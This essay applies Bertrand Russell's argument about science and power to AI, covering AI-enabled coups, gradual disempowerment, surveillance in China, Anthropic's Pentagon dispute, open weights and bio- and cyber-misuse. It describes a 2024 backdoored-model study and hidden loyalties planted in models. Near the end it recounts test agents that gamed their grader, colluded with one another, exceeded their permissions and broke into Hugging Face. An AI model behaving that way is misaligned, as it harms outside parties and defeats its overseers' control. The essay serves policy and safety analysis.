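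These are claims about what would be possible, not what is likely. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow its makers' intentions, and Finnveden and colleagues say that if this problem remains unsolved, AI systems might end up ruling instead. They also point out that some stability could be good, because people might use it to protect democracy or basic rights. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its author's case for the importance of this century, and calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is more thorough, but Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out every way an AI system's goals might drift.

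One of Caplan's objections is that no country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to conquer the world. The American atomic monopoly, which lasted only four years, supports him. But MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could drive a century of technical progress in under a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a five-month lead would be worth about as much as a four-year lead at normal speed. They also fear that a leading power might attack before its rivals caught up, which is what Russell was prepared to risk in 1948.

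MacAskill and Moorhouse want to prevent the outcome Russell called the only solid hope. They propose spreading data centres and the supply of computer chips across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many groups. They also say work on power-sharing agreements has to begin before AI speeds up research. Countries have a selfish reason to sign while they do not know who will lead, but a country that already had a decisive lead would need a motive closer to kindness.

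## AI and rulers who need fewer followers

Every ruler in *Icarus* needs followers. Governments need soldiers to fight, clerks to collect taxes and teachers to bring up loyal children. Inventions make these people easier to direct but do not make them unnecessary. In *Power* (1938), Russell thought it half true that all power rests on opinion. The argument for this view is that an army is useless unless its soldiers believe in their cause or at least trust their commander. David Hume had made a similar point in 1741, when he wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals but had to lead his own soldiers by their opinions.

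Followers can also refuse orders. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow. The attempt collapsed within three days, partly because officers of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building.

Several recent writers fear that AI could do the work of soldiers, clerks and police, who would then lose their power to refuse orders. Suppose a president needs 100 people to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 3 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 5 per cent. If AI does the work of 90 of them and never exposes the order, the chance rises to about 74 per cent. This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, whereas real people watch what their colleagues do. But it shows why a ruler who needs fewer helpers is safer, even if most helpers are obedient.

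AI could replace distant officials, while the telegraph only made them obey sooner. Russell came closest to imagining this when he described injections that would make workers submissive, but rulers would still have needed those workers' labor.

### Seizing power with few helpers

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden (who had also co-written *AGI and Lock-in*) and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* through Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to use such systems for a coup, even in an established democracy.

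One danger is that AI systems might obey leaders rather than serve institutions. Army officers usually swear loyalty to a constitution or a crown, and they have a legal duty to refuse plainly illegal orders. An AI system has no such duty unless its developers build one in. If they train it to obey the person in charge, a president could replace officials with AI a few at a time and defend each change as a cost saving. He might end up with a civil service and part of an army that would help him cancel an election.

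Another danger is that someone who controls an AI system's training might make it secretly loyal to them while it behaves normally in tests. If the system helped to train its successors, it could pass this loyalty on. Several ministries and armed services might use a single company's models, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups.

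Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in 2024 that part of this is possible. They trained a model to write safe computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. But a date is a very simple trigger. A model that had to recognise the right moment for a coup, and hide its purpose until then, would be much harder to build, and its makers could hardly test it without risking discovery.

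The remaining danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, explain how this could happen. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at an AI company. A company that used its best model to do their work could build a better one and increase its lead. It would then have a reason to stop selling its best models, because outsiders could learn from them. It might gain a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed.

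Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies and governments to agree that no AI system should help anyone seize power illegitimately, and that military AI should obey the law as well as its commanders' orders. They also want independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and security strict enough to prevent even senior executives from tampering with training. Several independent groups would have access to powerful AI, so that no single office or company had a monopoly.

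Stix and colleagues want each company to decide in advance who may use a powerful internal system and for what purposes, and to set up a board to supervise that use. Companies would also tell selected government agencies what their systems could do. This would make it harder for an executive to plot in secret. But it might help a head of state who wanted to misuse the systems, unless legislators received the information too.

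### Losing power without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power even if nobody tried to take it from them. They think governments and markets serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Governments and businesses also need human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

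They apply the argument to three things that states get from their citizens. One is tax revenue. If taxes on workers provide £60 of every £100 a government collects, a general strike would soon leave it short of money. If AI companies provided £95 instead, the government could ignore the strike, but not the companies. Some governments already get most of their revenue from oil, and political scientists have argued that this lets them give less attention to their citizens.

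States also depend on citizens to staff their police forces and armies. A government has to avoid doing too much harm to its soldiers' families, and individual soldiers can disobey. AI could take over much of this work and make surveillance so thorough that the state could stop protests before they grew. Clerks and judges now use discretion when they apply a rule. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, they might become too complicated for people to understand or challenge.

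In this account, the result can come about without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on having people check every decision may lose business to a faster rival, and an army that does so may lose a battle. The changes may look like progress for a long time, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. People might also get richer while their share of economic power shrank. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy.

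Kulveit and colleagues argue that laws passed to stop this may only move the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for example, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They also doubt that governments, markets and public opinion will reliably correct one another. Tobacco companies used their profits to influence politicians and the public for decades, and AI companies could do the same.

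Kulveit and colleagues probably underestimate how long institutions can last after the conditions that produced them disappear. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies are careful not to offend them, because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while earning enormous sums from it since the 1970s. This suggests that countries would do well to strengthen their institutions before AI replaces much human work. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. No country has tested whether elections can survive when the state hardly needs its citizens.

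### Changes to Russell's premises

Both arguments resemble Russell's but need different premises.

| Russell's premise | If a small group seizes power | If people lose power without a plot |
|---|---|---|
| Science leaves desires as they are | Kept | Dropped, because AI also changes culture and so what people want |
| The added power goes chiefly to those who already hold power | Replaced: it goes to the few who control AI, including some outside government | Replaced: it goes to organizations and AI systems, and rulers may eventually lose it too |
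| Rulers' purposes are mostly bad | Dropped, because one willing group is enough | Dropped, because competition is enough |
| Science supplies no better purposes | Kept for rulers, though developers might train AI to refuse them | Kept, because AI pursues whatever markets and states reward |

The most important change is to the third premise. Russell's argument required that most statesmen of his time had bad purposes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume only that someone with the opportunity might take it. If ten people could each attempt an AI-enabled coup, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try is about 40 per cent. This weaker assumption supports a weaker conclusion, since they describe something that may never happen, whereas Russell said that science was already doing harm.

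These changes also affect Russell's two remedies, kinder rulers and world government. Kinder rulers would help against a coup but would do less to stop people from gradually losing power. A kind employer who kept all her staff might lose her business to a competitor who replaced his with AI. World government would end the military competition that pushes states to rely on AI. But it would also make it possible to seize power over the whole world in a single coup, and a government with no foreign enemies would need its people even less.

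AI changes the fourth premise in a more hopeful way. A telegraph line carries any order, but developers might be able to build AI that refuses some orders. If it refused reliably, it could restrain a ruler better than frightened or ambitious officials do, depending on who decides what it should refuse.

### Facial recognition in China

China provides some of the best evidence that AI can already strengthen a government against its people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of local unrest since the early 2010s with Chinese police purchasing records. Police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area, mostly in the following three months. They also bought more of the high-resolution cameras the technology needs.

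Testing whether the technology worked was harder, because police tend to buy it where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest. Weather that usually encouraged unrest had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more facial-recognition AI. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so the result does not seem to come from a general advantage of places with modern technology.

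Police forces that bought more of these AI systems later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is what one would expect if AI reduced the number of followers a government needs. But the study shows only a reduction in hiring, and the analysts in those jobs could still refuse to cooperate.

The purchases also helped the companies that made the technology. Two years after a company won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it was producing about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Huxley had argued that science favoured large organizations because they paid for it. In this case, the police helped to pay for further development of a technology that strengthened the police.

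Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and events a few months before their study appeared show why that caution is sensible. In November 2022, crowds in several large cities protested against strict Covid rules, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. The police used phone records and facial recognition to find protesters. The government also dropped most of the rules within weeks, though the policy's cost and the spread of the virus probably influenced that decision too. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, has recorded thousands of protests a year in China since it began counting in 2022, many of them over unpaid wages or unfinished homes.

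In a later paper, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial-recognition AI from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. A government may therefore not need its own AI industry to benefit from the technology.

### Few companies, but several rivals

A small number of companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI models. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied about 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of the computing power had risen from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent. Most of that gain came from the share held by universities and governments. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power and China 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the data cover only a fraction of the world's AI computers. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft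 and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, much of it in data centres.

The AI industry is concentrated, but no company has a monopoly. A company whose rivals are only a few months behind would struggle to overthrow a government, because the government could turn to those rivals for help. Rivals also have a reason to expose one another's misconduct. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI among the main dangers of rapid progress, and such a takeover is much less likely while several groups have similar systems. This protection would weaken if AI research sped up so much that a lead of a few months became decisive. Smaller companies and foreign governments can also copy or download capable models, which spreads power more widely but creates other dangers.

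Competition between companies does much less to restrain a government that wants to misuse AI, because the government can look for another supplier if one refuses to help. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how this can work.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic worked for the military under a $200 million contract with the department and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. But it would not let the department use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Both uses would let a government do with machines what used to require large numbers of police or soldiers.

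The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they intended to remove the company from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared its models a significant security risk. The department ordered the models removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

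Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision under the other law by two votes to one.

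The majority reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but said the law was concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the government treat a model's trained refusals as a security risk, even though training AI to refuse is one of the main safeguards against an AI-enabled coup.

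The department has a serious argument too, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Many people would not want a private company to decide what an elected government may lawfully do. A supplier that can train a model to refuse certain orders could also give it a hidden loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about hidden loyalties, but Anthropic had told the department exactly which uses it would not allow. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on the company's control of training and its ability, in theory, to send updates.

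On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The case was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear it, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

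Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business, so other companies have a strong reason to avoid a similar fight. But the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and the company was able to sue and win one of its two cases. Companies in an autocracy would be unlikely to sue the government and win.

### Whether soldiers and judges will still matter

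The Anthropic case supports the objection that courts can still restrain a government. South Korea is a better example, because soldiers and judges both helped stop a president there. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to hold a vote, they rejected the decree unanimously, and Yoon withdrew it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it said the Assembly had been able to act quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

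This is good evidence that a coup is difficult in a democracy whose soldiers are human. It also shows what protection a country could lose by replacing them with machines. Drones guarding the Assembly would have carried out their orders fully unless their makers had designed them to disobey such orders. Courts also rely on people to enforce their judgments, so a president whose machines obeyed only him could ignore a ruling against him.

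Courts are also slow. The Anthropic dispute had lasted about eight and a half months by 20 November. At the tenfold pace of progress in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a case that long would span about seven years' worth of technical change, and the systems at issue might be obsolete before the judges ruled.

A different objection is that AI will not replace soldiers, police and officials for a long time. The war in Ukraine partly supports this view. By 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties, but both armies still needed hundreds of thousands of people, including many to build, fly and repair the drones. New military technology can create nearly as many jobs as it removes. Arresting people, guarding buildings and holding territory are also physical tasks, and robots are much worse at them than AI models are at office work.

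This objection is stronger against gradual disempowerment than against a coup. A state could ignore its citizens completely only if machines did nearly all the work it needed. Someone planning a coup needs to replace people only where a refusal would ruin the plan, such as in communications, intelligence and a few military units in the capital. After a successful coup, though, the new ruler would have to govern people who could strike or refuse to pay taxes. Such resistance might defeat a ruler who seized power before AI could replace most workers.

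*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because people who lost their jobs or their say in government might vote for strict limits on AI or attack data centres. Either could delay progress while people still had the power to change course. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a country that stopped would fall behind others that did not. That reply is convincing for armies, where falling behind can mean defeat, but less so for public services, since a country can keep human judges and tax officials at some extra cost without losing a war.

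### Rules for companies and their models

The United States has few legal checks designed to stop anyone using AI to seize power. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An external auditor might find a hidden loyalty in a model or an executive's misuse of an internal model. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would appoint its overseer, so it offers little protection against a president who wants to misuse AI.

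State laws have more force. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers must also send state officials summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of AI, which partly addresses the concern of Stix and colleagues about secret build-ups of power. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims.

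However, California's law does not require an independent audit. It defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, injuries and financial damage from events such as attacks with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A company could secretly make its model loyal to its chief executive without creating a risk that clearly fits this definition. In December 2025, Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so states may not be able to keep their rules.

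Some developers have written their own rules against helping people seize power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, argues, much as *AI-Enabled Coups* does, that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check. It therefore asks Claude to refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI's published rules for its models also forbid using them for mass surveillance or in ways that would undermine people's participation in civic life.

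These rules are more specific than any current American law, but they have two weaknesses. Anthropic says its constitution applies to its general models and that some specialised ones do not fully fit it, and governments are likely to want specialised models for military and intelligence work. Developers can also change their rules and retrain a model that refuses their orders, whereas a soldier's reluctance to shoot his neighbours does not depend on his commander's permission. The rule against seizing power may therefore restrain Anthropic's customers better than Anthropic itself, unless people outside the company can inspect how it trains its models.

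## AI in the hands of the weak, and AI that disobeys

Russell assumed that new weapons would belong to governments and that scientific instruments do what their holders want. AI puts both assumptions in doubt. It may let a few people do harm that once required a state, and it sometimes acts against the wishes of the company that built it.

### When small groups gain

Russell mentions disease as a weapon only once in *Icarus*, when he says that bacteriology "may enable us to exterminate our enemies by disease". By "us" he means a nation at war, and he does not consider that a few people with a grudge might use the same knowledge against their own country. Yet small teams could already grow dangerous bacteria. In 1915 Anton Dilger, an American-born doctor working for Germany, grew them in a house near Washington to infect horses bound for the Allied armies.

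Like contraception, a weapon favours small groups if they can use it cheaply and in private. It must also be hard for the other side to defend against. In 1881 a handful of Russian revolutionaries killed Alexander II with home-made bombs, but they had no means of governing in his place, and his son ruled more harshly.

A group with a weapon that could kill a million people would have great absolute power to do harm, but it still could not collect taxes or enforce laws. The rulers' relative power might even grow if frightened citizens accepted more surveillance. Russell's claim that science strengthens governments could therefore still be true even if misuse greatly increased. But he would be wrong to consider only the rulers' purposes, because the purposes of everyone able to use the weapon would matter too.

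Lack of skill has given some protection against mass killing. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had thousands of members, trained scientists and plenty of money, yet its earlier attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin apparently harmed nobody. Grey and Segerie argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that AI could make up for this lack of skill, so that one motivated person might do what once took teams of experts.

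### A trial with 153 beginners

Laboratory work takes practice as well as knowledge, so a model that answers biology questions well may still be little help in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices there. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use.

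The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, although chance could explain the difference. For 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group completed the step. But the models often made mistakes about DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

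Nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial effect. The results for the core tasks are consistent with AI having multiplied the success rate by anything from a quarter to 2.6. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but they could not rule out a small negative effect. A determined group would also have more than eight weeks and would probably include someone with training.

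The trial is good evidence that AI had not given beginners the skills of virologists by mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about the stronger models of 2026, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with them. Developers' own assessments are more recent. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders need to check such ratings, because a company may want its model to sound powerful but will find a model over the threshold costly to sell.

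### Spies and blackmailers

AI can do more of the work in hacking because hacking needs no laboratory. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. Claude sometimes gave the hackers passwords that did not work, so they had to check its results.

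That campaign fits Russell's argument well, because AI made an existing government's spies more productive. An Anthropic report from August 2025 described a case that fits it less well, in which a single criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms, some of them above $500,000.

The models have become better at hacking since then. In "Path to Astra", published in September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the company's highest level of hacking risk. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

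### The conflict over open weights

Such limits work only while nobody else offers the same abilities. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon be as good at hacking as OpenAI's.

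A developer that keeps its model's weights private can watch for abuse, cut off a user or correct a fault. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, often with only a little further training.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models have "no undo button" and that the lack of any widespread catastrophe so far is not evidence that they are safe. The second claim is too strong, since several years without a catastrophe are some evidence that the models people could download in those years were safe. They are much weaker evidence about a model that can hack as well as Astra.

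Keeping the best models closed makes everyone else depend on a few companies and the governments that supervise them, a danger Russell would have recognised. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares research on AI safety and AI ethics, identifies the central disagreement as how much centralized control over AI is justified. It quotes Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya, who in 2019 already weighed "malicious use vs. concentration of power". Restricting access reduces the danger of malicious use but increases the danger of concentrated power, while open release does the opposite.

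*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that openness also lets outsiders check developers' claims, lets organizations keep sensitive data on their own computers, and makes it easier to adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. It argues that the most capable open models mainly help well-funded attackers, because running and retraining them takes expensive computers. But once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards, it can publish the altered model for less skilled people to use.

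Open release can also help powerful groups. When Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance, the department had to look for another supplier. A government that downloads an open-weight model doesn't need a supplier's permission and can retrain the model to stop refusing. Open weights make it harder for one group to monopolize powerful AI, but they also remove one safeguard against AI-enabled coups.

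### Who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that keeping a model closed delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A spy agency or a large criminal gang may be able to steal the weights, copy the model's behaviour or use a competing foreign model, but the many small organizations and volunteers who maintain the world's software often cannot. Secrecy may therefore delay defenders more than the most dangerous attackers.

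Commey's mathematical model gives each group a constant chance per year of obtaining a substitute. If the average wait is *w* years, the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/*w*). The table is based on his starting figures for skilled attackers and defenders, and on the assumption that amateur attackers cannot obtain a substitute. The last column gives the increase in each group's chance of having the capability after a year if the developer publishes the model immediately.

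| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Increase from open release (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 |
| Amateur attackers | No substitute | 0% | 100 |

In this example, open release helps defenders more than skilled attackers, but it helps amateurs most of all. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how much damage amateurs can do, how well defenders use the model, and how much harm comes from being unable to recall it. Commey compared four policies: permanent control, early access for defenders, open release with safeguards, and open release with hardly any. He assumed his figures rather than measuring them, and when he varied them, each policy came out best in some cases. His results cannot settle the dispute, but they show what each side would have to measure.

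### A head start for defenders

One compromise is to give defenders a model before everyone else. Z.AI, a Chinese AI company that helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, did this with its model GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first. Other users could then use it, but without access to the weights. Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

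A head start works only if defenders repair their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If repairs take three months on average and skilled attackers take as long to find a substitute as the table shows, a four-month head start has about a 65 per cent chance of working on Commey's assumptions. A full year raises this to about 80 per cent. A longer head start hardly helps, because the remaining danger is that attackers find a substitute before the repairs are finished.

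Tse and colleagues would let developers publish a model if the risk remained acceptable even after someone had tampered with it. Developers would release riskier models in stages or only to approved users, and withhold the most dangerous ones. Tse and colleagues also recommend removing hazardous material from the training data, because teaching a model something it never learned is harder than undoing its training to refuse. But a user can still give the model the missing information. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* is stricter, allowing open weights for the lower tiers but not for the most capable systems.

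All these schemes need someone to decide who counts as a trusted user. Russell's average official would probably approve a large bank or a government agency before a volunteer programmer or a critic of the government. A compromise meant to spread access could therefore favour the strong, unless the rules were public and people could appeal against a refusal.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both sides of the argument over access mostly assume that AI will do what its user wants. In July 2026, OpenAI's models disobeyed the company while it was testing several of them on hard hacking problems. OpenAI ran many copies, known as agents, and meant to keep them apart from one another and from the internet.

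*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of these agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another research group.

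Nobody at OpenAI had ordered an attack. Many of the agents had been trying to solve impossible problems and began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the required answers. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the automatic marking system would also check how they had obtained those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the marking system made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

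Many agents noted that the attack went beyond their task and joined in anyway. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know for about a week what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

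OpenAI says that in these tests it did not apply the safeguards it uses for customers or monitor the agents' reasoning. It calculates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, its customer settings made agents over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in this way. These figures are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI, which wants people to believe the problem can be fixed.

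The outside investigation had limits too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI, which they considered often unreliable, to read the enormous transcripts. They also did not check OpenAI's own report. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR had documented dozens of incidents besides the break-in across the major AI companies.

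### Power that serves nobody's purpose

It is debatable whether the agents disobeyed, because OpenAI had given them a test to pass and they went to extraordinary lengths to pass it. But Russell claims that science "enables the holders of power to realize their purposes", and OpenAI's purpose was to measure what its models could do. It did not want them to break into another company, damage OpenAI's own systems and delay its research, and in this case greater technical power helped neither the strong nor the weak.

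Russell knew that human servants could act on their own, as his provincial governors did, but he never imagined a machine doing the same. A telegraph can break down, but it cannot decide to send a different message. AI agents may bring back some of the independence that governors lost to the telegraph, because they can act faster than people can check. OpenAI, for example, learned of the attack about as late as an emperor might have learned of a war his governor had started on his own.

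Such failures could be rare and still do serious harm. If one run in 10,000 went badly wrong, a company that started a million runs a day would have 100 bad failures daily. The AI would still do what the company wanted nearly all the time, so Russell's claim would usually be true. But the damage from a few failures might outweigh the good from the successful runs.

Unreliable AI might discourage a coup attempt, because the plotter could not be sure that it would carry out the plan. But it is a poor replacement for reluctant soldiers. The South Korean soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly in 2024 helped protect parliament, whereas an AI system that fails unpredictably is as likely to fail when parliament relies on it as when the president does.

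If developers learn to make AI fully obedient, Russell's argument will apply more strongly than it did in 1924. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that human misuse "may begin with a system working exactly as intended". An obedient system would work as well for a secret policeman as for a doctor, and neither would have to worry about subordinates who were lazy or who refused on principle. Publishing its weights would make the system available to blackmailers too.

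Developers can also try to train AI to refuse harmful orders, but that is different from training it to obey. After the break-in, OpenAI began training its agents to stay within their permissions and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. This should make a similar attack less likely, but it might also make it as hard for an outsider to talk an agent out of its owner's orders as to win over the injected workers in *Icarus*.
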